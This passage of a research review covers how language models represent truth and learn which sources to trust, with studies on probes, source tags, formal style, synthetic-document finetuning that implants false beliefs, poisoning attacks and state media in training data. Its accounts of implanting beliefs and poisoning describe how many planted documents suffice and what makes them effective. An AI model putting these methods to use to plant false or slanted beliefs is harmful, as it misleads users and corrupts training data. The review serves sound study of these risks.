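A direction can even reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter open model from Google. They found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, but it reversed when the prompt announced that it was "opposite day". They then fitted a direction that still separated the answers under that prompt, and replayed a conversation in which an AI system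 discusses its own consciousness. By the end, answers that had looked factual along this direction, such as denying subjective experience, looked non-factual. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

One might expect such reversals from a system trained to predict text, because a claim's consistency with what the speaker has been saying is often more useful for prediction than its truth. But the simplest version of truth co-occurrence, with a single bit for the whole conversation, does not easily explain why the science answers stayed stable, since a change in that bit should have shifted them too. Gemma's activations seem to track what this speaker accepts on this subject, which is closer to a persona than to a judgement of whether the passage is true.

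Probes are also hard to interpret. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn its task from the labelled examples instead of revealing something the model represents. It also cites Orgad and colleagues, who found that a model may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one, and that signals of truthfulness transfer poorly between datasets. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and proposes probes with more than two classes.

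Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that probes are often better calibrated than a model's outputs when those outputs are uncertain. A probe can therefore be more accurate than the model's own answers without the model hiding anything, although some researchers have concluded from such disagreements that models lie.

### Truth as the most common answer

The main limit of Ravfogel's experiments is that, in their artificial world, the true answer is defined as the one that appears most often with a subject, and false answers are random. The network therefore learns whether a claim agrees with most of its training data. If 99% of passages repeated the same set of myths and the rest gave random answers, the network would memorise the myths, and a correct answer would trigger the mismatch signal.

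False answers are as regular as true ones if every false passage draws on the same fixed set of wrong answers, so that France always goes with Rome. A model that has memorised both the true and the false answers but can't infer which kind a passage contains gives the true answer a probability of ρ and the false one 1 − ρ, so its average loss is H₂(ρ). A model that can infer this has a loss of zero. The difference is H₂(ρ), the same as with random falsehoods.

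The model therefore has just as much incentive to sort passages into two camps, but, as in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic world, that incentive does not depend on which camp is right. Ravfogel and colleagues did not train a network on such data. Their circuit compares each claim with a single stored answer, so it might not form when every subject has two answers.

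## Can a model learn, during training, which sources to believe?

If a model can sort its training text into groups, it could also learn more from one group than from another. For example, if archives have helped the model predict other text, the record that dates the tunnel to 1951 might affect it more than the message-board post does, even when nothing in the question points to an archive.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) calls such a change implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning usually involves an algorithm designed to make a network better at learning. Here the model is trained by ordinary gradient descent on next-token prediction, and any change in how it learns from later text is a by-product.

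### Tags with a good or bad record

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random aliases. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions with answers (what did xyz do? queen) and on separate definitions that linked an alias to a name (xyz is Cleopatra). Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters that had no meaning from pretraining. The training had two stages:

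| Stage | Tag | Example of a definition | Training answers about the alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Fit somebody else |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

Stage 1 included 1,000 people for each tag, with five questions about each person. Stage 2 included 320 new people for each tag, so the two tags were equally common. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person named in the definition. The two tags were therefore also equally accurate in stage 2.

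The model still gave more correct answers about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, with new aliases and tags each time. They show the differences only in graphs and describe them as small but significant. The test questions contained no tags, so the model could not have used a tag in the prompt to decide which source to imitate.

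The gap reflects how much each set of definitions affected the model's answers to questions, not how well the model memorised them. Within each stage, the training loss was practically the same for both tags, so the model predicted the right name from an alias equally well with either tag. Stage 2 contained no questions, so using one set of definitions more than the other did not lower the loss. It would have done so if questions like those in stage 1 had followed.

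The model did not learn to ignore the unreliable source completely. In stage 1, it did slightly worse on people with wrong definitions than on people with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that seeing an alias next to a name creates some association between them, even when the answers contradict it.

### What the effect depends on

In the main experiment, the reliable tag was always right and the unreliable one always wrong. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. The difference in treatment grew as the tags became more informative. At 95% reliability, the model relied more on the tag than on the evidence about a particular alias. A wrong definition with the usually reliable tag influenced it more than a correct definition with the usually unreliable one, even though the model had trained on five answers that contradicted the wrong definition.

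The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. This may be because the task requires background knowledge. For example, detecting that an answer conflicts with a definition naming Socrates requires some information about him. On a harder set of questions about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed the effect.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also list T5-3B, a model with a different architecture, as a successful replication, but the evidence for this is weak. In one version of the experiment, accuracy fell during training, and they write that it is not clear what was going on. Another version, on films and books, showed no sign of the effect.

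The effect depended heavily on word order. It was clear when the name came last in the definition, as in "tag, alias, name". When the alias came after the name, the model did badly on direct questions about who an alias was, and the tag made no difference. This fits the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A trusted source may therefore have little influence if it states a fact in an order that doesn't match the question.

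Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave some of the new definitions in stage 2 a third tag, which had never appeared in stage 1, and then asked the model for the name behind each alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider on this test than on questions about people's lives, but the model did best with the new tag. That is hard to explain if the model was simply learning which tags to trust.

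The researchers could not explain this. If stage 1 had taught the model to learn more from the reliable tag, a new tag should have done worse than the reliable one. On this test, stage 1 instead seems to have reduced learning from both familiar tags, and more so from the unreliable one. When the researchers mixed all the data into a single stage, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

The basic effect does not require a pretrained model. In a toy version, each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether that number was in a list of eight. A small network trained from scratch showed a weak but statistically very clear effect over 50 runs. An image network trained on grids of handwritten digits also showed the effect. In the toy version, adding more training questions for each alias made the model far more accurate, but correct definitions then stopped helping,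 because they had been useful only while the questions left the alias's number uncertain.

### Why would ordinary training do this?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main proposal is gradient alignment. Suppose the model takes a small training step of size η on a definition. The loss on a question about the same alias then changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −η × |g_d| × |g_q| × cos θ,

where g_d is the gradient for the definition, g_q is the gradient for the question, the bars denote their lengths and θ is the angle between them. If the gradients are at right angles, learning the definition does nothing for the question. The closer they are to pointing the same way, the more it helps.

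Earlier research found that gradient descent on small batches tends to settle where different examples have similar gradients. In stage 1, aligning the gradients of a correct definition and its questions does little harm, because both point to the same person. If the definition is wrong, alignment would push the answers towards the wrong person and raise the loss. The model should therefore end stage 1 with better alignment for definitions that carry the reliable tag. If that alignment depends on the tag, it should carry over to new definitions with the same tag.

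The measurements mostly fit this account. After stage 1, but before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with the gradients of their questions. The gradients of these definitions were also larger in magnitude, which by the formula above increases the benefit of each step.

Another measure of similarity, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no difference or possibly a difference in the opposite direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to the longer gradients. For example, two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 have a squared distance of 1.8. Two gradients of length 1.2 with a cosine of 0.3 are better aligned, but their squared distance is larger, at about 2.0. For the definitions in stage 1, all the measures favoured the reliable tag.

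Varying the batch size is another test, because the tendency towards similar gradients should weaken as batches grow. The effect of the tags did weaken, and it almost disappeared when each update used all the data. But the model also became less accurate at everything, so the loss of the effect could have another cause.

Gradient alignment also comes close to describing the effect rather than explaining it. If a small step on a definition improves the answers, the gradients must be aligned to some extent. We still need to explain how stage 1 produced the alignment, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bias of small-batch training is responsible.

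Selective retrieval is an alternative explanation, in which the effect arises when the model answers. On this account, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tags, and in stage 1 it learns to retrieve only those with the reliable tag. It stores new definitions with that tag in the same way, so it retrieves them too.

If the model checks an alias's tag before answering, its activations during a test question might show which tag the alias had. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the tag. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance, and it could not detect whether the alias had a definition at all. When the alias came before the tag, the probe could predict the tag. The model used definitions with the reliable tag more in both cases, so it probably does not check an alias's tag before answering.

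In a July 2024 summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov called selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated". In a modified version, the model would retrieve only from where it stores definitions with the reliable tag, and would get noise when nothing is stored there. A probe should then be able to distinguish that noise from a stored name, but it couldn't.

Perhaps the model just learns that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not". Knowing that qwe is not Marie Curie reveals very little about who qwe is, so the model would have reason to use that definition less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by replacing the tags with those words and skipping stage 1. The model learned more from "is" on questions about a person's name, but not on questions about facts such as the country where the person lived. In the main experiment, the gap appeared on both kinds of question, so using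 the two phrases only partly reproduced it.

### Newspapers against novels

Web pages differ in style, even though they don't have random tags that mark their reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a model learns more from some styles when texts contradict each other. They invented 1,000 people and made up two conflicting versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied and employer. Five biographies in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second. A newspaper-style biography might begin "Born on May 29, 2012 in Nanjing, China", and a novel-style one "Once upon a time".

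Li and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on these biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to two short, plain sentences, one for each version of a fact. Both versions had appeared equally often, so a model without a preference should favour each style in about 50% of comparisons. Mass splitting cannot explain a departure from 50%, because each side has exactly one answer.

The table shows how often the model favoured the version from the first source in each pair.

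| Sources compared | All five facts | Birth date | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Scientific report, novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Newspaper, social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Good spelling, bad spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Scientific report, social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Newspaper, scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
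| Social media, novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons. Much of the preference for formal text and good spelling comes from birth dates, and the preference is modest for the other facts. The score counts narrow and wide wins equally, so 63.9% is not the probability that the model gave to the newspaper's facts.

The model might prefer the newspaper's version only because the plain test sentences read more like a newspaper than a novel. To check, Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel. The model still preferred the newspaper's version in 64.8% of comparisons. Its preference fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates but rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for the subject studied. The overall preference seems robust, but its strength for each kind of fact depends heavily on the wording of the test.

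Other models had similar preferences. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model preferred the newspaper 77.3% of the time. Two Chinese models, tested on Chinese biographies, preferred it 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. Pythia preferred good spelling only 53.3% of the time, so a model can strongly prefer formal style without strongly preferring careful spelling.

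When the biographies did not conflict, LLaMA-2-7B learned the facts faster from newspaper and scientific styles, and ended up more accurate. This could reflect trust in formal text, or formal sentences could connect a name to its facts more directly. The results on word order from Krasheninnikov and colleagues make the second explanation a serious possibility.

### Changing which source has support

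Li and colleagues propose that models learn to favour text with features that are common in text that agrees with the rest of the pretraining data. Newspapers presumably agree with the other data more often than novels do, so a model would come to learn more from newspaper prose.

One experiment tested this using features the model had no prior associations with. Each biography began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers were split into two groups, and those in group A always contradicted those in group B. For some people, the training data also included biographies without a named source, most of which agreed with A. For the people used in the test, it included only one biography from each group, so nothing in the data showed which was right.

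When the extra biographies were evenly split, the model favoured neither group on the test people. As the split became more uneven, it increasingly favoured the group that the extra biographies supported. At nine to one, the preference grew until around the tenth pass through the data, then levelled off.

In another version, the marker was a range of numbers rather than a particular name. Every biography came from "Global News", but group A had volume numbers below 1,000 and group B had numbers above 1,000. The model learned to favour the better-supported range, although this required it to compare numbers.

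When the newspaper names came at the beginning of the biographies, the model had similar internal representations for newspapers from the same group. Li and colleagues also moved the names to the end, where they could not affect how the model processed the facts before them. The representations then no longer separated the two groups.

They then used the same method on newspaper and novel styles. The preference for newspapers fell to about 50% when the extra biographies supported both styles equally, and the model favoured the novels when the extra biographies agreed with them nine to one. If the original preference had come only from clearer sentences, balanced support should not have removed it. The reversal also shows that finetuning on a fairly small set of invented biographies can override a preference formed in pretraining.

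### Agreement is not truth

The people in these biographies are fictional, so neither version of their lives is true. The model learned to favour a source because other text was consistent with it.

This is a sensible way to predict text. When nine out of ten unattributed biographies agree with newspaper A, the best estimate for a person without one is that such a biography would have about a 90% chance of agreeing with A. The model has no unattributed biography of this person to learn from, so it extends the pattern it learned from other people. Its trust in A is an estimate of how likely the rest of the text is to agree with A.

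An earlier experiment by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), reported in *Taken out of context*, fits this interpretation. They finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that matched one of the outlets. Berglund and colleagues tested the model on the remaining 20.

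| How often unattributed text matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures in the right-hand column are averages over five rounds of finetuning. The test used only 20 chatbots, so chance could explain the 60% in the last row, where neither outlet was more reliable. The scores show which outlet the model favoured but not how strongly, because a model that always gives its most probable description would score 100% with only a slight preference. The 92% in the second-to-last row therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model trusted TechNews more than it should have.

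The test asked the model only to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the model would behave like the chatbot described by the more reliable outlet, but the early results were inconclusive. Even without conflicting sources, acting on a description was harder than recalling it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise found a larger gap when they asked for a name than when the model had to use the name to answer something else. Learned trust may be easier to detect when a model repeats information than when it uses it.

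Trusting sources that agree with other sources can favour the truth when errors are scattered. In the first bridge example, 40 documents give 1932 and the other 60 are divided evenly among six wrong years. Another document picked at random agrees with a correct one 39% of the time, but with a wrong one only 9% of the time. A source that is usually right will therefore match more of the other text, even though most documents are wrong. A model that learns from bridges which sources to trust could apply that to the archive record about the tunnel.

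If all 60 wrong documents give 1923, a wrong document agrees with another document 60% of the time, and a correct one only 39%. The source that repeats the error now has the better record, so the model would learn more from that source's next claim, whether or not the claim is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way, because they appear to support each other.

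Learned trust can therefore spread an error beyond the subject where it began. A model that only matched frequencies would repeat 1923 because most documents give that year, but it would not become more inclined to accept the same source's date for a tunnel. In the experiments on tags and invented newspapers, models applied a source's record to claims about people for whom they had no other evidence.

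### Source markers in pretraining

These experiments finetuned models on short artificial texts that repeated the same few markers. Pretraining data is much less tidy. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, point out that developers usually train models on unlabelled documents from many sources, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Documents on the same subject also seldom appear together during training, so to detect a contradiction, a model usually has to compare a new document with what it has already learned, without a clear record of where it learned it.

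Some developers have tried adding the labels. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address in front of its text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinary model's average score on standard tests with 33% less training data. They left out the addresses in a final phase of training so that the model could work without them.

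Gao and colleagues also tried scrambled addresses, which hide the site's name but still show which documents belong together, and concluded that the addresses mainly served to group documents by source. So the addresses don't seem to help by telling the model which sites have a good reputation. The scrambled addresses resemble the tags in the random-tag experiments, which had no meaning until the model learned what went with them. Unlike those experiments, this one did not test which of two conflicting claims the model would adopt.

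*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses helped models learn to predict text in less time. *Beyond URLs* (2025) compared other labels and found that detailed ones, such as a finely graded score for a document's quality, sped up pretraining, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. Combining the detailed score with the web address gave an extra advantage early in training, but it faded.

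A web address lets a model learn about each site separately, whereas a coarse label groups thousands of sites together. If a model also needs to distinguish individual sites to learn which to trust, labelling pages only as reliable or unreliable might achieve little. But faster learning and higher test scores are indirect evidence about trust, since a marker can also help a model memorise more, as Allen-Zhu and Li found when they marked frequently repeated biographies.

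Labels can also hinder learning. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial text produced by formal grammars, with and without labels describing how the text was produced. Models trained with the labels were worse at inferring this information from short prompts, but caught up when the prompts were longer. A label gives the model the source directly, so training puts less pressure on it to infer the source from the text. Labels might therefore weaken a model's ability to recognise an unfamiliar kind of speaker, an ability the truthful-persona hypothesis depends on.

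Neither Li and colleagues nor Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested learned trust in a full pretraining run on real text. Li and colleagues say that the cost was too high and that their findings may not apply to real data. Some evidence also suggests that the effect is easy to overwhelm. *Believe It or Not* (2025) finetuned models on documents written to implant false facts, and found that the models often absorbed the claims even when the documents contained clear signs of being false.

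## Do large models absorb consistent falsehoods?

Krestnikov predicted that a model would give a true rule and an equally simple false one about the same probability. When he trained small models on mathematical problems with both right and wrong solutions, they usually did learn a false rule about as well as the true one if it was equally consistent. Those models learned mathematics from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge for the false rule to contradict. But a new falsehood may contradict many of the facts that a large pretrained model has already learned.

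### Implanting one false claim at a time

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied such clashes with synthetic-document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. For each claim, they began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then wrote news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

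They implanted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, and sorted them into four levels of plausibility. "Cutoff" here means the date when the model's original training data end.

| Grade | Example of an implanted claim | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the original training data |
| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no general knowledge |
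| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. One implanted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked the finetuned model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models generally used the implanted claims in tasks like these, though less reliably when the claim was egregious. Some claims also affected answers on distant topics. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers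 are to find planets around other stars.

The researchers then tested whether the model would abandon the claims when challenged. They told it that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model held to most claims in all of these tests, but was least consistent on the egregious ones. More reasoning did not help it reject the claims either. In one test, Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, considered both baking temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, and settled on the false 450°F.

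The gravity claim is an example of a brittle belief. The model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when it had to criticise a text that contained it.

To test whether the finetuned models were only pretending to believe false claims, Slocum and colleagues compared them with an ordinary model instructed to pretend that a false claim was true. The ordinary model answered simple questions as if the claim were true, but often dropped it when told to scrutinise its reasoning, which the finetuned models seldom did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) nevertheless warns that beliefs implanted by such finetuning may still be role-play or depend on the context. The gravity result is a clear example of dependence on context.

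Slocum and colleagues also used probes to compare the model's internal representations of implanted claims with those of ordinary facts. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, again except for the egregious ones. In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted by the same method. This test detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims.

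A model can still believe a false claim that a probe can detect. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and a probe could detect that. But a linear probe could find no such trace of the most plausible falsehoods.

### What mattered in the documents

To find out what makes the method work, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that contradicted the description of the false world in places, supported it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them in several ways, each to fix a different fault. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed with the description, and therefore with each other, and when they stated its content directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

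The number of documents mattered too. In runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, models typically began to adopt the claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models answered direct questions in line with most of the before-cutoff and subtle claims. Belief in the egregious claims kept growing with more documents. For the more plausible claims, many passes through a smaller set worked about as well as one pass through a large one. But for one egregious claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 different ones.

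With the total fixed at 40,000, documents written from many different prompts were no more effective than documents written from a few when the model was asked about the claim directly, but they were much more effective on tests that required it to apply the claim elsewhere.

Before any finetuning, Slocum and colleagues could predict how well the model would absorb a claim. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false answers. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the 24 claims were absorbed (an r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were much weaker predictors.

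Belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size across several open model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

### Why did credible names make no difference?

The experiments on random tags and invented newspapers suggest that a model learns more from sources with a good record. Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rewriting their final set of documents. One version attributed everything to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. All three versions implanted the belief about equally strongly.

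This conflicts with learned trust less than it might seem to. In the newspaper experiments, the sources contradicted each other, so even a slight preference for one source could decide which version the model adopted. The synthetic documents all agreed, so the model had no competing versions to choose between. The amount of text could also have hidden an effect. If a famous name made each document 20% more effective, 40,000 documents would have the same effect as 48,000. For a plausible claim that was already well established with 10,000, the difference would hardly show.

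Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, as a preference for formal text would predict. But the drop was largest on a test that gives the model highly technical passages, and the rewriting had also made the documents more generic. The experiment therefore does not rule out learned trust, but it shows that credible names add little to belief when tens of thousands of documents agree.

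Source names affect how models handle contradictory texts in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models in *Whose Facts Win?* and found that the models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information reversed this preference.

### Saying that the capital of France is Berlin

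Direct questions can make a falsehood look better established than it is. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each capital. When they compared the true and false capitals directly, the models gave the false one a higher probability 96–100% of the time.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested the same models with a game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" After the false training, the program picked the false capital in only 3–21% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than after matching training on true statements. The game's rules can correct a single wrong answer, but this doesn't fully explain why the rates were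 so low. On individual questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model gave answers that fit the false capital only 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% after truthful training.

The false statements may have stayed shallow because they contradicted very familiar facts and came from a few sentence templates instead of varied documents. Slocum's results suggest that both factors matter, since variety helped claims spread, but the egregious claims remained brittle even with variety.

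The falsehood also caused errors that the direct test missed. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, but it chose the false capital only 10 points more often. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can arrive at a third city.

### Does related knowledge protect a fact?

A false claim about the capital of France also conflicts with related facts about the French parliament, the Eiffel Tower and the German government. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing such related facts makes a model's knowledge more stable. They chose questions that a model answered correctly every time and checked how well it knew related facts, such as other details of the same person's career. Then they added wrong or misleading messages from other agents to the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16 points on the questions whose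 related facts it knew best and by 26 points on those whose related facts it knew least.

That pressure came from a prompt, whereas training changes the model itself. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested training by pairing facts, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold, with plausible wrong answers. They then trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of the correct and incorrect versions.

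| Share of new text giving the false answer | Responses that gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically, 25–35% of responses gave neither answer clearly. Among the rest, the false answer made up roughly 7–14% in the first row and 36–51% in the second, close to what frequency matching on the new text alone would produce. Earlier knowledge made an obvious difference only when nearly all the new text was false, and even then it kept only a minority of answers correct.

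Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, common facts than for specialised ones, which counts against the idea that a fact resists change just because it appeared often in training. However, their training text contained only the disputed facts. In normal training, text about Paris would keep reinforcing related knowledge.

This affects how to interpret Slocum's results. The inverse-square law is connected to much of the rest of physics, but textbooks also state it directly many times. Either fact could explain a low prior probability for the false version. Separating the two explanations would require implanting falsehoods that contradict equally common facts that differ in how connected they are to other knowledge.

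### Number of documents or share of the text?

Larger training datasets make a falsehood harder to spread only if the number of documents needed to teach it to a model grows with the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied documents planted to change a model's behaviour. About the same number of planted documents was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

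This finding concerns a triggered behaviour rather than a belief, since the models behaved normally unless a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. If the phrase occurs only in the planted documents, every document containing it continues in the planted way. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data will therefore learn that continuation, and adding clean text without the phrase doesn't change those frequencies. A false claim about vaccines, by contrast, competes with everything else people write about vaccines.

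Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Without using a trigger, they trained models from scratch on ordinary web text plus a very small amount of text that favoured one company over a rival. The models' preference for the company grew with the share of slanted text. At a given share, the preference was about as strong in models with 1.3 billion parameters as in those with 65 million. The larger models had trained on twenty times as much text, including twenty times as much slanted text, which suggests that an untriggered preference depends more on the share of slanted text than on its total amount.

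Later instruction tuning weakened the preference, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the larger ones kept less than 15%. Slocum's researchers implanted their claims in models that had already been instruction-tuned, so the claims did not go through that training afterwards.

### A story about arson

Invented capitals and laws of physics are convenient for experiments, but they are unlike most false claims in circulation. For example, during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had actually reported taking various kinds of legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

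Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the misleading posts, the model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected versions and 1 after the neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 assertions.

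The models often repeated the story without the figure of 183. In a further experiment, training on posts with the misleading wording produced the same story even when the posts gave the correct number, 24. A check for the false number alone would therefore miss much of what the models had learned. Very little of a model's general knowledge contradicts such a story, since people do light bushfires and police do arrest them.

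### State media in training data

Governments can produce agreement among documents on a scale few other sources can match. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and articles from an official study app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the search term.

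Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Even if a model learned to treat text from official web addresses as unreliable, most of the matching text in its training data would still come from other addresses.

Waight and colleagues next tested how such text affects a model. They took Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese, and trained it further on either scripted articles, other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. After 64,000 scripted articles, it described China as a democratic country, whereas the original model had described it as autocratic.

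The other state-controlled news had a weaker effect. Waight and colleagues suggest that consistent phrasing makes coordinated text easy for a model to learn, which would fit Slocum's finding about agreement. But scripted articles may also be more favourable to the government, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits this account. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they picked it about half the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly in that country, models gave relatively more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues replicated these results with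 newer models. They acknowledge that the comparison across countries is correlational and that none of their studies is decisive on its own. The studies also measure slant more directly than error, because a favourable answer can be true.

In some languages, a few governments supply a large part of everything a model can learn from. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in a large public web collection, compared with less than 1% of English pages. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, nearly 60% of those pages come from outlets under government control. (Many of the rest, like most state media pages in Norwegian, come from broadcasters with editorial independence.)

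Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, which removed text that could have contradicted the controlled outlets.

### How often does anything contradict a real falsehood?

A model is more likely to absorb a falsehood when false documents agree on it, but tends to absorb it only shallowly when it conflicts with the rest of the model's knowledge. This protects against claims such as a flat Earth, which is incompatible with time zones, satellites and long-haul flights. Few harmful falsehoods conflict with so many other facts. A false number of arrests, a politician's invented remark or a rumour about a contaminated vaccine contradicts reports of the particular case and hardly anything else. In Slocum's grades, these are closer to the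 golfer example than to the law of gravity.

Popular misconceptions, such as the myth about summer or those in TruthfulQA, are often subtle in Slocum's sense. But they also attract direct rebuttals, which Slocum's synthetic documents did not contain. Whether a model absorbs them then depends heavily on how much text supports each side, as it did in Churina's mixtures.

Sometimes the rebuttals are missing because the law forbids them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, argues that Russian-language web text on certain topics reflects a single state-endorsed view because the state suppresses the alternatives, so the project filtered its Russian data. Text in other languages may contradict that view, but models transfer knowledge between languages imperfectly. Waight's scripted articles had their largest effects in Chinese and in languages that share parts of its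 writing system, and Churina's implanted falsehoods also transferred imperfectly. A model can therefore learn the contradicting facts from English text and still give the state's version in another language.

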